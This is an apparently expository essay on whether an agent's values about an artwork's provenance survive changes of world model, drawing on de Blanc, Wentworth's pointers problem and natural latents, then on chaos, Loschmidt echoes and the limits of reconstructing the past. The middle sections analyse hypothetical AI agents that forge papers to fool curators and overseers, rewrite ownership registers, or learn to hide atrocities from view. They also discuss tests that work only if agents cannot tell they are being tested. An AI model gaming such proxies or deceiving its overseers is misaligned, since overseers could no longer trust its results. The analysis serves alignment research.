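Unlike the corridor's ends, the two canvases look the same to the agent. Suppose the old model has a state o, worth 100, in which the museum has the original, and a state r, worth 20, in which it has the replica. The agent can wait or swap the canvases, and it gets the same sensor reading in both states. The new model has a single state g, "a canvas hangs in the museum", and predicts the readings as well as the old one does.

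Let p be the probability that φ gives to o when the new state is g. Every condition holds exactly except φT₁ˣψ ≈ T₀ˣ, because the new model can't reproduce the difference between o and r. For each act, the mismatch is

−log₂ p − log₂(1 − p) bits,

which is smallest at p = ½. The value of g is therefore ½ × 100 + ½ × 20 = 60. The agent now values the museum at 60 whichever canvas hangs there, so it will sell to the dealer for any payment. Its old invoice makes no difference, because de Blanc's method uses only the structure of the two models and ignores the 90% confidence that made the canvas worth 92.

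A new model with two states, 1 and 2, does not solve the problem if they behave just like o and r. Matching 1 with o and 2 with r reproduces every prediction, but so does the reverse. De Blanc requires that the labels of states make no difference, so nothing favors either match. The result depends on the program's random starting point, and half the time the agent ends up wanting the replica.

An accurate date tag on each canvas, visible to the agent, would be enough to prevent this, because the wrong match would then predict the wrong dates. The method can therefore carry a value about origin into a new model when the origin affects something that both models predict.

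### Would exact physical states help?

Suppose the new model is the three-bit world of canvas x, wall heat y and escaped light z. If the old model contains only o and r, and nothing further happens, knowing the exact states doesn't determine which ones are "original", because all 70 ways of labelling four of the eight present states "original" and the other four "replica" match the predictions equally well.

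The result changes if both models also cover last year. The old model then has two earlier states, one in which the museum's canvas is dry and hanging in a house and one in which it is wet on an easel, and the agent's sensors can distinguish them. In the old model, the house leads to o and the easel to r. The sensor readings force φ to match the four starting states with h = 0 to the house. The exact laws turn those four into 000, 011, 111 and 100, so φ must match these present states to o. These are the states in which y = z, so the method has recovered the rule for telling the histories apart without being given it.

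This repair works only if the old model reaches back to a time when the two histories looked different, the new one includes everything that has interacted with the canvas since, and the laws are reversible. Someone must also find the match. De Blanc concedes that the method is ad hoc, applies only to a certain class of models and is computationally intractable for large ones. A model of every particle in a gallery would be far too large for any program to search.

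### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent translates between its own successive models, but the same difficulty arises when one agent acts on behalf of another. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) considers an AI that tries to help a person whose world model differs from its own. Most variables in a person's model are latent, meaning that the person infers them and doesn't observe them directly. Examples include trees, other people's happiness and the year a painter finished a canvas.

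Wentworth argues that human values are mostly functions of latent variables, and that they depend on what those variables actually are rather than on anyone's estimates of them. Suppose someone pays to have their name etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. They care whether the name is really there, even though they may never find out if a technician leaves it off.

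The pointers problem is to determine what, if anything, the variables a person cares about correspond to in the world or in another agent's model. An AI that uses the person's model inherits its bad predictions, but a better model may not contain those variables. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI whose model has no ghosts can't simply look up how happy they are.

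A canvas's origin is in a better position than a ghost. The painter did or did not paint it, and under reversible laws the world still contains a difference for the variable to correspond to. The AI's model may contain no such difference, however. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a formal definition of translation that makes the obstacle clear. Let λ(ξ) be the list of features that a person's ontology assigns to a course of events ξ, and λ̂(ξ) the list that the other ontology assigns. A linear ontology translation is a linear map Ψ such that

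Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ)

for every ξ. If the AI's ontology assigns the same list to the history in which the canvas dates from 1890 and the one in which it dates from last year, Ψ would have to turn one list into two different ones. No function can do that.

Vanessa Kosoy proposes a way around this in a review published with *The Pointers Problem*. The designer permanently fixes one basic model and defines the reward r on its states. The agent may consider only hypotheses that refine this model. Each hypothesis comes with a map ι from its states to the basic model's states. The map must agree with the transitions in both, and the reward for a state s is r(ι(s)).

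If the basic model contains o, r and the act of swapping them, the one-state hypothesis g is ruled out. Mapping g to o fails because swapping turns o into r but leaves g unchanged, and mapping g to r fails for the same reason. The agent therefore can't lose the distinction between an original and a replica, though it may still be unable to tell which canvas is which. Kosoy leaves open what guarantees are possible when hypotheses predict the same observations.

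### When translation is guaranteed

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask which latent variables an agent can be sure of translating. Alice and Bob have each learned a model of the same environment. They agree on the probabilities of two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever one he uses.

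The theorem rests on two conditions. A latent variable Λ satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ:

Pr(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = Pr(X₁ | Λ) × Pr(X₂ | Λ).

For example, the bias of a die mediates between two batches of rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one batch from the other. Λ satisfies redundancy if either observable alone determines it, so that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

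for some functions f₁ and f₂. The color of a bicycle is redundant over small patches of a photograph of it if every patch shows the color. In the approximate version, each observable may leave up to ε bits of uncertainty about Λ, or H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an approximate example. Any sizable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and the detailed states of distant chunks are roughly independent given that temperature.

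If Alice's and Bob's variables both satisfy mediation, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent. The exact case has a short proof. Given any value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But redundancy makes f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. Each value of Bob's variable therefore allows only one value of Alice's.

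For the converse, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. He could also use X₂. If Alice's variable must be a function of Bob's in both cases, X₁ and X₂ must each determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

### Does provenance pass the test?

In the three-bit world, it fails. Let h be the canvas's origin, X₁ the heat y and X₂ the light z. Since h = y + z (mod 2), knowing only y or only z leaves a full bit of uncertainty about h. Mediation also fails, because y and z are not independent given h. Someone who knows that the canvas is the original can work out z from y. When h is unknown, y and z are independent, so Bob can explain them without a latent variable, and Alice's h is not a function of anything in his model. No other division of the three bits into two observables works, because at most one side can contain both y and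 z.

An origin can pass this test if people have recorded it in several places. Let X₁ be the entry in the gallery's stock book and X₂ what the painter's grandchildren remember. Suppose originals and replicas are equally common and each source is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the other. The sources are then independent given the true origin, and each leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. By the approximate theorem, any latent variable with which Bob fully explains the agreement between the sources leaves at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the origin, roughly the uncertainty of someone who is 97.6% sure. A physical trace can be another source if it is outside the canvas, such as an unfaded rectangle on the wallpaper where the painting hung for decades. Redundancy plays the same role in Mason's account of records.

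The sources must also be independent given the canvas's origin. Suppose instead that the clerk and the grandchildren both repeat what a dealer told them, and that the dealer lied about one canvas in ten. The entry and the memory always agree, and either one reveals what the dealer said. The natural latent is the dealer's claim, not the canvas's origin. Bob's model is guaranteed to contain the claim, but someone who knows only the claim still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the origin.

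Depending on the choice of observables, the natural latent can also be what an original and its replica share. In *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Alice draws random green and purple lines on a sheet of paper. She sends Bob a copy with the purple lines erased, and he adds purple lines of his own. Someone who knows the plan and wants to predict Bob's picture from Alice's needs only the green lines, because her purple lines don't help predict his. Likewise, if the two observables are the painter's canvas and the workshop's copy, the natural latent is the composition that both show. The painter's touch, which the collector cares about, corresponds to Alice's purple lines and is left out of the latent.

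Using exact physical states restores redundancy. Let X₁ be the complete state of the world last year and X₂ its complete state today. Under reversible laws, either one determines the canvas's origin. But the origin doesn't mediate between them, because each state determines the other in every detail, so only a variable that contains the whole microstate can mediate. Bob's model is therefore guaranteed to contain the origin if it fully explains how the two states are related, but no agent inside the world could store such a model.

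### Limits of the theorem and a withdrawn proof

The guarantee does not extend to every pair of minds. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observables, agree on how to divide the world into those observables, and use latent variables that fully explain how the observables are related. Natural latents don't always exist, and useful ones are usually only approximate. Even when one exists, the theorem shows that a translation is possible but doesn't identify it, so Alice and Bob still have to work out which of their words refer to which variables.

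Worked examples are also scarce for concepts like "original". *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes the literature for relying on gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, rarely treating abstract concepts, and not distinguishing carefully enough between a category and an individual, such as dogs in general and one particular dog. Because provenance concerns an individual's past, the gas example does not show how well the theory handles provenance.

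Wentworth and Lorell also had to withdraw a related result. Under the deterministic definition of redundancy above, each observable fixes the latent variable. A weaker, stochastic definition requires only that, once someone knows one observable, the other adds nothing about the latent variable. In an example discussed under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), the temperature of a room affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person has goosebumps. If both happen below the same temperature, either observation reveals which side of that threshold the room is on, so the side is a deterministic natural latent. The exact temperature is only a stochastic one, because neither observation reveals it.

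In August 2025 they announced a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one with comparable errors. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) report finding a fatal flaw in the proof after about 20 hours of working through it. The web version of *Natural Latents* now carries a correction, and the theorem about Alice and Bob does not depend on the faulty proof. Harwood and Gillen still thought the result was true. In their numerical searches, the best deterministic error was never more than about 1.82 times the best stochastic one. According to a note added to the original announcement, a new proof followed a year later.

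For the canvas, the result concerns how much detail about the past survives translation. An insurance list and a family photograph might both show that the canvas existed by 1900, but not the day the painter finished it. The exact date is like the temperature, and "by 1900" is like which side of the threshold the temperature is on. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee covers only the coarser fact, but that is enough to rule out a workshop copy made last year.

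### The recorded owner and the rightful owner

Ege Erdil, who raised the question about path-dependent values, gave an example from property law. Under John Locke's theory of property, the rightful owner of a house depends on its whole history, including who built it and whether each later transfer was voluntary. In practice, societies keep some information about ownership in present records, such as deeds and registers. Erdil worried that an AI trained on human judgments about ownership might learn to identify the recorded owner instead of the rightful one.

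Suppose an AI learns from 10,000 houses, three of which have undetected forged deeds. The labelers trust the deeds, so the rule "the recorded owner" fits all 10,000 labels, while "the rightful owner" fits 9,997. Fit and simplicity both favor the record. Erdil noted that the outcome depends on which rule is simpler in the AI's own representation, and that a rule about the present may well be simpler than one about history. An AI that has learned the record and then optimizes hard for people to own their houses might take bizarre actions, such as rewriting the register.

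The case of the canvas and the dishonest dealer has the same structure. The records are consistent with each other, so we should expect a predictive model to contain the history they describe, but the value people had in mind concerns where the canvas actually came from.

Good concepts alone would not remove the danger. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that an AI has to build its goals on the same concept humans use, and that keeping track of "quoted human concepts" is not enough. An agent could know exactly which canvas people would call the original and still pursue only a convincing label.

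### Documents, beliefs or the microstate

Suppose the museum has a replica, correctly identified as one in its papers. Three agents each score the outcome at 100 or 20. The first gives 100 if the papers describe the canvas as the original, the second gives 100 if the curators believe it is the original, and the third uses the previous section's function u of the exact physical state. Forging papers costs 5 and convinces the curators 90% of the time. Buying the original costs 60, and it comes with genuine papers that convince everyone.

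| What the agent values | Do nothing | Forge papers | Buy the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 20 | 95 | 40 |
| Curators' beliefs | 20 | 87 | 40 |
| Exact state | 20 | 15 | 40 |

The agents that value documents or beliefs both forge, while the agent that values the exact state buys the original. Forgery can't satisfy this third agent, because nothing it does now will change who painted the replica. But it could still be dishonest. If the museum already owned the original but had lost its papers, and the curators were planning to sell the painting, this agent might forge new papers to keep it there.

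A value about documents survives a change of model most easily, because the documents affect what the agent observes. De Blanc considers an extreme version in which utility depends only on the agent's sensory inputs. The possible inputs stay the same when the model changes, so the utility function needs no translation. De Blanc rejects this version because the inputs are only a proxy for the changes that designers want to see in the world, and an agent may manipulate its inputs. An overseer can easily check what documents contain, but this doesn't establish whether they are true.

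Beliefs are also fairly easy to check, since the overseer can ask the curators. But if the forgery fools the overseer as well, every answer will look like success. Wentworth describes an AI that asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. People rank a world low if they notice mass graves in the pictures, but not if the pictures leave the graves out. The AI may conclude that people want atrocities to stay out of the news. An agent that learns from curators' reactions might similarly conclude that the museum is happy with replicas as long as nobody notices.

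No overseer can read the exact state of the world, so the last agent's overseer also has to rely on records. Requiring more records makes forgery less attractive. If the museum requires n separate documents and each costs 5 to forge, the agent that values documents gets 100 − 5n from forgery and 40 from buying the original. It forges if n is below 12 and buys if n is above 12. When it buys, it behaves like the agent that values the exact state, although its values haven't changed. A more capable forger, for whom each document costs 1, would keep forging until n reached 60.

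An overseer could also keep a sealed file on the origins of a few canvases and give the agents a chance to forge papers for them. This distinguishes the agents only if they don't know about the file and can't tell they are being tested. It also works only for canvases whose origins someone has recorded. For any other canvas, a direct check would require running the present state backwards.

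## How precisely must the present be known to run it backwards?

Anyone who wants to run a canvas's present state backwards has to measure that state first, and every measurement has some error. How much the error matters depends on how fast it grows during the calculation. For a free particle it grows slowly. An error δv in the velocity becomes an error δv × T in the position a time T ago, so going back ten times as far takes one more decimal digit. In a chaotic system the error grows exponentially,

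δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt),

where δ₀ is the initial error and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the growth rate. If the result is useful only while the error stays below some size Δ, then δ₀ must be smaller than Δe^(−λt). The number of decimal digits this takes is

log₁₀(1/δ₀) = log₁₀(1/Δ) + λt/ln 10.

Each further stretch of ln 10/λ into the past therefore costs one more digit.

Running the planets further back requires little extra precision. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen, 2020) cites an estimate that errors in the solar system grow by a factor of e about every 5 million years. Each additional digit of precision in the planets' present positions and velocities therefore extends the backward run by about 11.5 million years.

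Retrodiction requires knowing the present to as many digits as prediction does. Wolfson (2025), in *Quantum Inaccessibility*, points out that the Lyapunov exponents of a classical system come in pairs, λ and −λ. Running the laws backwards swaps the two, so errors grow equally fast in both directions of time.

### Three collisions in air

Suppose we know the direction of a nitrogen molecule to within a small angle θ, in radians. It travels a distance ℓ, the mean free path, before it hits another molecule. By then our estimate of its position may be off to one side by ℓθ. If the molecules are hard balls of diameter d, this error changes the estimated angle of the line between their centers at impact by about ℓθ/d, and the estimated direction of the rebound by a similar angle. One collision therefore multiplies the error in direction by roughly ℓ/d.

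Wolfson gives a mean free path ℓ of 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ meters, a molecular diameter d of 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ meters and an average of 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds between collisions. Each collision multiplies an error in the molecule's direction by about ℓ/d, or 232. An error of a millionth of a radian grows to 0.0002 radians after one collision and 0.05 after two. After three collisions, or about half a nanosecond, it would be more than 12 radians. The calculated direction would then have nothing to do with the real one, so it couldn't be used to reconstruct the molecule's past.

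Better measurements help very little, because each collision uses up log₁₀ 232 ≈ 2.4 digits.

| How far back | Collisions per molecule | Digits needed for each direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 6 | 13 |
| 1 microsecond | 5,600 | 13,000 |
| 1 second | 5.6 billion | 13 billion |
| 1 year | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

(Wolfson gives the precision needed after about a nanosecond as one part in 10⁶ in one place and one part in 10¹³ in another. The collision figures support the second.)

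Quantum mechanics also limits how precisely a molecule can be aimed. A narrow wave packet spreads faster than a wide one, so after a molecule with momentum p travels a distance ℓ, its sideways spread is at least about √(ħℓ/p), where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For nitrogen at room temperature, this minimum spread between collisions is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ meters, which is more than the molecule's diameter, so nobody could aim a molecule well enough to determine the outcome of even its next collision.

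Wolfson puts the quantum limit at about a nanosecond and concludes that the time-reversed state is still a solution of the equations, but that no physical operation can select it. That may well be right for someone who has to prepare each molecule's position and velocity, but it doesn't apply if they can reverse the forces between particles without knowing where the particles are, as experimenters have done with nuclear spins.

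### Why a small error produces a false past

Even a slight error in the description of the present usually produces a wrong past, in which entropy rises instead of falling as the calculation goes back.

A painter opens a jar of turpentine in a closed studio, and after a while the vapor fills half the room. Very many microstates match this description. In nearly all of them, the vapor would go on to spread through the whole studio even if we reversed every velocity, because a typical state remains typical when reversed. After the reversal, the vapor would return to the jar in only a tiny fraction of the microstates, those in which the molecules' positions and velocities are correlated in exactly the way that their escape from the jar produced.

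A measurement error disturbs these correlations, so the measured state is almost certainly a typical one. If we run it backwards, the vapor draws toward the jar until the error grows too large, and then spreads out again. In the calculated history, vapor once filled the studio and later gathered near the jar by itself.

The effect is easy to calculate for Ebtekar's walkers, whose used dice record their moves. Each step adds ½ to the variance of a crowd's positions. Suppose a large crowd starts at 0 and takes 100 steps, each walker with its own dice. Someone then measures the used dice precisely enough to read each walker's last ten correctly, but the readings of the earlier ones are random numbers.

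| Steps undone | True variance | Calculated variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 45 | 45 |
| 50 | 25 | 65 |
| 100 | 0 | 90 |

The crowd started at a single point, but the calculation has it starting more spread out than it is today. An eleventh correct digit would move the turning point back by only one step. Each step obeys the laws, so you can't tell from the calculation itself where it goes wrong.

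Varnish yellows and cracks as its entropy rises, so running a painting backwards from a slightly wrong microstate would probably give a history in which the canvas was yellower and more cracked in 1890 than it is now, and in which nobody painted it. Anyone would reject this history, but only because they already know something about the past that the calculation left out.

### Three bodies and forty digits

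Gravity allows a cleaner test, because three bodies are enough for chaos and a computer can store their complete state. In *Numerical verification of the microscopic time reversibility of Newton's equations of motion*, Portegies Zwart and Boekholt (2018) reversed the Pythagorean problem, in which bodies with masses 3, 4 and 5 start at rest at the corners of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. They fall together and swing around one another until one escapes.

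The test had four steps.

1. Calculate the orbits twice, the second time with the lightest body moved by 10⁻¹⁰.
2. Stop both runs at time 100, in units where the gravitational constant is 1. By then the difference between them has grown about a billionfold, to roughly 0.1.
3. Reverse all the velocities and continue for another 100 time units.
4. Check whether both runs return to their starting positions, with the difference of 10⁻¹⁰ between them restored.

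An error made at the turning point can grow a billionfold on the way back, so recovering a difference of 10⁻¹⁰ requires an initial error below about 10⁻¹⁹. Portegies Zwart and Boekholt succeeded with an integration tolerance of 10⁻²⁴ and 136-bit numbers, which hold about 40 decimal digits. Double-precision numbers hold about 16. Their less accurate runs did not return to the start. They concluded that earlier reports of irreversibility in such systems resulted from numerical error, not from Newton's laws.

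For the first 28.6 time units, errors took 28.9 units to grow by a factor of e. At that rate, each extra digit of precision adds 67 units of recoverable history. Then, possibly because of a close encounter, the growth time fell to 2.1 units, and each extra digit added only about 5.

A calculation can be exactly reversible and still give a false history. One program that uses whole-number arithmetic and is reversible by design returned to its starting point, but it could not resolve the close encounters, so the orbits it calculated in between were wrong.

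### Black holes and the Planck length

Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen asked how often such reversals succeed. They took 1,212 different triangles of three equal masses at rest, ran each until one body escaped, reversed the velocities and checked whether the triangle came back. They repeated this with tolerances ε down to 10⁻⁷⁰, using numbers with about 300 decimal digits. The longest run took a month. The fraction f of triples that failed to return followed a power law:

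log₁₀ f = 0.029 log₁₀ ε + 0.15.

At ε = 10⁻¹⁶, close to double precision, the formula gives a failure rate of about 49%. Lehto and colleagues had earlier also found that about half of such triples failed, and concluded that no amount of computer time would help. Boekholt and colleagues showed that extra digits do help, but slowly, with ten more digits roughly halving the number of failures.

They then applied the formula to three black holes, each of a million solar masses, that start about a parsec (3.3 light-years) apart. A parsec is about 10⁵¹ Planck lengths. The Planck length is the distance at which physicists expect quantum effects on space itself to matter. At ε = 10⁻⁵¹ the formula gives f ≈ 0.047, so up to 5% of these triples would need an accuracy finer than the Planck length. The paper calls them "fundamentally unpredictable".

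The calculation assumes Newtonian gravity, point masses and no angular momentum. Boekholt, Moerman and Portegies Zwart later relaxed the first assumption for the Pythagorean triangle in *The relativistic Pythagorean three-body problem* (2021). With relativistic corrections that conserve energy, the orbits still reversed, and in the most relativistic runs errors grew about a thousand times less. When they included energy loss through gravitational waves, relativity mostly shortened the triples' lives, so errors had less time to grow. Relativity already affected how long the triples lasted at a mass scale of a million suns, so the 5% figure may not hold for real black holes. The equations with energy loss can't be reversed, but that is because they leave out the waves that carry the energy away.

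In *The paradox of infinitesimal granularity*, Portegies Zwart and Boekholt (2022) found that three-body systems with more angular momentum last longer, which gives errors more time to grow. About 10% of them were sensitive to a relative change of 10⁻⁷⁰.

The three-body results don't show that the triples' past is gone from the world. Newton's equations contain no Planck length, and whether a position has digits finer than that is a question for a theory of quantum gravity. The 2022 paper claims that time is irreversible for such systems, but it assumes that wave functions collapse spontaneously and that chaos magnifies the resulting random jolts. Unless collapse or some other physical process erases the digits, the results show only how many digits an investigator would need to reconstruct the past.

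A statistical result may matter more for provenance than the 5%. Boekholt and colleagues compared how long the triples lasted in their crudest calculation, with ε = 10⁻⁶, and in their most accurate one. Individual triples often had very different lifetimes, but a statistical test could not distinguish the two distributions. A crude calculation can therefore be right about triples in general but wrong about a particular one, and provenance questions, such as which of two canvases dates from 1890, are about particular objects.

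### Reversing the motion of real spins

In quantum theory, an error in the state doesn't grow in the same way, because unitary evolution preserves overlaps. Measuring the state of a gas well enough is still hopeless, because the overlap between the true state and the measured one is tiny to begin with. If the description of each of N molecules has a small probability ε of failing a test against its true state, the whole description passes with probability (1 − ε)^N ≈ e^(−Nε). For a liter of air, ε would have to be around 10⁻²² or less for the description to have an appreciable chance of passing.

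An error in the forces does build up, however. Physicists study it with the Loschmidt echo, named after Josef Loschmidt, who argued in 1876 that a gas with all its velocities reversed should retrace its path. A system starts in the state |ψ₀⟩, evolves for a time t under a Hamiltonian H₁ (the operator that determines its evolution), and then evolves back under H₂. The echo is the probability of finding it in its original state:

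M(t) = |⟨ψ₀| e^(iH₂t/ħ) e^(−iH₁t/ħ) |ψ₀⟩|².

If H₂ equals H₁, the two exponentials cancel and M(t) = 1. García-Mata and Wisniacki (2026) explain in a review that real reversals are never exact, so the echo decays. Hahn's spin echo undid the effect of an uneven magnetic field on separate spins. The "magic echo" of Rhim, Pines and Waugh went further and reversed the interactions between spins.

*Error-resilient Reversal of Quantum Chaotic Dynamics Enabled by Scramblons* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a modern version of the experiment using powdered adamantane, a solid whose molecules each contain 16 hydrogen nuclei. The spin of each nucleus interacts with the spins of nuclei in neighboring molecules.

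1. A magnetic field of 9.4 tesla aligns the spins very slightly, by about one part in 100,000.
2. A repeating pattern of radio pulses shapes the interactions between the spins. They evolve for a time t, and the alignment turns into correlations among a huge number of them.
3. Another pulse rotates every spin by a small angle φ. This is a deliberate disturbance of known size.
4. The pulses then follow a different timing, which changes the sign of the main part of the interaction. The spins evolve "backwards" for a time t.
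5. A coil measures how much of the alignment has returned.

The pulses reverse the main interaction but not some smaller terms. In simulations of eight spins, the leftover error was about 3% of the main interaction. Li and colleagues fitted the recovered fraction of the alignment with the formula

F(φ, t) = 1 / (1 + a e^(κt) + bφ² e^(κt))^(2Δ).

Here κ is the rate of exponential growth, a measures the accidental reversal error, b measures the effect of the deliberate rotation, and Δ sets the shape of the curve. The accidental error has the same effect as an extra rotation by an angle √(a/b), and both grow as e^(κt). An experimenter who reduces the value of a by a factor of ten can wait only ln 10/κ longer for the same echo. This is the quantum counterpart of needing one more digit of precision for each further stretch of the past.

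The formula comes from a theory in which collective excitations called scramblons spread information through the system. The formula fitted all 27 combinations of interaction and spin axis. In the theory, κ must also be the same for every choice of axes, and the fitted values mostly agreed to within a few percent, though they occasionally deviated by up to about 16%. This is good evidence for the formula, since the separate fits could have given different values of κ.

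Li and colleagues then corrected for the reversal error by setting a = 0 and keeping the other fitted values. They measured the spins' sensitivity to the deliberate rotation by the curvature of F at φ = 0. In the raw data this sensitivity rises and then falls, because the accidental error destroys the signal. With a = 0 it becomes 4bΔe^(κt), the steady exponential growth that the theory predicts for a perfect reversal. The correction therefore recovers a growth rate and a curve, but not the spins' alignment, which the experiment had failed to restore. At late times, when little signal is left, the corrected curve also depends heavily on the theory.

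### Google's Quantum Echoes

Google's experiment, described in *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics* (2025), used a programmable chip instead of a powder. A random sequence of operations U entangled the chip's quantum bits (qubits). The program then disturbed one or more of them with an operation B, applied the inverse of U, and operated on a different qubit. The main version ran this loop twice before measuring.

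If the disturbance is too far away to have influenced the measured qubit, the reversal undoes U completely and the qubit returns to its initial value. Otherwise, the result shows how U connected the two places. Without a reversal, the differences in signal between random circuits fell below 0.01 after nine cycles of operations, whereas with one they stayed above 0.01 for more than 20 cycles. The qubits therefore still held information that a reversal could reveal after an ordinary measurement could no longer detect it.

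*A verifiable quantum advantage* (Mi and Kechedzhi, 2025) describes running 103 qubits of a 105-qubit chip through the forward and backward evolution. The hardest test used 65 qubits and took about two hours, while a supercomputer would need an estimated 13,000 times as long. The team checked the method on 40-qubit circuits, which a conventional computer could still simulate exactly.

The chip's circuits were less chaotic than a gas. A referee notes in the *Peer Review File* (2025) that they scramble information more slowly than the maximum rate, so the signal remains measurable. According to Nature Asia (2025), the experimenters call the circuits a "toy model".

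### Reversing a system and reading its past

In both experiments, the experimenters already knew the system's past because they had prepared the starting state and chosen the interactions. They then applied the reverse of those interactions to the same spins or qubits. They did not measure the scrambled state and calculate its history, and they didn't need to know its exact details because the system itself retained them.

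Reversal could in principle also reveal an unknown past. If a colleague had secretly aligned the adamantane's spins along one of two axes, the same pulses would partly restore the alignment and show which axis it was. But the experimenter would have to know how long the spins had been evolving and under what interactions, and be able to reverse those interactions.

Nobody has that control over a canvas. To undo a year of its history, a conservator would have to reverse the sign of the forces between the molecules of the paint, the walls and the air, and send back the light that has left the building. More practically, Google's team proposes using echoes to learn unknown details of the interactions inside a molecule. They would learn about the laws a system obeys, but not about what happened to it.

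### Do echoes fade only because of errors?

Physicists disagree about why echoes decay. *Information acquisition, scrambling, and sensitivity to errors in quantum chaos* (2024) attributes irreversibility in quantum mechanics to our inability to control the Hamiltonian. *Distinguishing Coherent and Incoherent Errors in Multi-Round Time-Reversed Dynamics via Scramblons* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) adds environmental noise as a second source. In their theory, chaos exponentially magnifies the effects of both control errors and noise, but without either, the echo is perfect however long the system evolves.

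A group around the physicists Patricia Levstein and Horacio Pastawski attributes more of the echo's decay to the system's own dynamics. In *Emergent perturbation independent decay of the Loschmidt echo in a many-spin system* (2019), they used pulses to vary the strength of the interaction between spins. With the interaction switched off, only leftover errors made the echo decay, so the decay gave a measure of their strength. With a strong interaction, the decay time followed the interaction's time scale, even though the reversal should have canceled the interaction's effect. Reducing the leftover errors would then do little to prolong the echo.

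*Loschmidt echo in many-spin systems* (2017) describes a "Central Hypothesis of Irreversibility", which holds that in an infinite system of spins, the dynamics amplifies any small part of the interaction that the experimenter fails to reverse, until the system's own time scale determines how fast the echo decays. Wolfson cites the echo experiments as evidence that irreversibility is intrinsic rather than caused by outside imperfections.

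The two sides are closer than they sound, as Li and colleagues' formula shows. Take Δ = ½ and no deliberate rotation. The echo then falls to one half when ae^(κT) = 1, or

T = (1/κ) ln(1/a).

The echo's lifetime T is 4.6/κ when the error term a is 0.01, and 6.9/κ when a is 0.001. Because reducing a tenfold lengthens T by only half, the decay may seem to depend almost entirely on κ, a property of the system, over the range that a laboratory can cover. But T grows without limit as a approaches zero.

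The disagreement is about what happens at much smaller errors. If the formula still holds there, each tenfold reduction in *a* makes the echo last another 2.3/κ. If the Central Hypothesis is right, reducing *a* stops making the echo last longer at some point, at least in a very large system. The data don't settle this because no experiment has removed the errors entirely.

Liu and Zhang propose a test that would at least separate errors caused by environmental noise from those caused by faulty reversal. An experimenter would run the spins forwards and backwards several times in a row. In their theory, the early loss after two rounds is twice that after one if it comes from noise, but four times as large if the reversal is faulty in the same way each time. So far they have checked this only in a numerical model.

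The case for intrinsic decay explains well what experimenters can achieve, but it is weaker evidence that a system loses its past, because even the Central Hypothesis, as stated, requires some small interaction that nobody reversed.

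## What if part of the encoding is out of reach or too hard to decode?

Better instruments can't measure what has already left. Some of the light that bounced off the wet landscape in 1890 went out through the studio window, and it is now more than 130 light-years away. A probe that set off after it at speed v would never catch up. If the light has a head start d and travels at speed c, the gap after a time t is

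d + (c − v)t,

which never shrinks, because v is always less than c. Only something already in the light's path, such as a cloud of dust, can send any of it back.

Heat takes longer to leave the Earth. A square meter of wall at room temperature emits about 4 × 10²² infrared photons a second. The other walls absorb most of them and emit new ones, but eventually the Earth radiates the heat into space. An agent on the Earth therefore has at most part of the world's microstate, and applying the inverse map U⁻¹ requires all of it.

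In the three-bit world, the light z only has to escape for the canvas's history to be hidden. An agent that knows the laws exactly and finds x = 0 and y = 1 is left with two possible states, 011 if the canvas is the original and 010 if it is the replica, and the odds are still 50:50.

How much it matters that some evidence escapes depends on how the world stores the fact. Suppose ten pieces of evidence each have an independent, even chance of escaping. If each piece is a full copy of the fact, the fact is out of reach only if all ten escape, so it stays within reach with probability 1 − (½)¹⁰, or about 99.9%. If each piece is a random bit and the fact is the sum of all ten (mod 2), every piece is needed, so the fact stays within reach with probability (½)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

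### Reversing a state and searching for a past

An agent that somehow had the whole state would not find the computation especially hard. A reversible process consists of small steps, and the same number of steps in the opposite order undoes it:

if U = G₃G₂G₁, then U⁻¹ = G₁⁻¹G₂⁻¹G₃⁻¹.

So if we fully know the laws and the state, calculating the past takes about as much work as calculating the future, apart from the extra digits of precision needed if the system is chaotic.

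Working from part of the state can be much harder. Suppose a computer multiplies the primes 61 and 53 to get 3,233. A reversible computer can't keep only the product, so it might output the pair (61, 3,233). Anyone with both numbers can recover 53 by division, but with only 3,233 they have to factor it. For primes a thousand digits long, the multiplication takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the result on an ordinary computer. The product still determines the two primes, even though finding them is impractical without the other number in the output.

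The most direct method is to try every possibility. If 100 bits of the state are missing, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, ways to fill them in. A computer that ran a billion of them backwards every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Even then, it would need a way to recognize the true past. In the three-bit world, trying both values of z is quick but doesn't reveal the true past, because both give a possible history.

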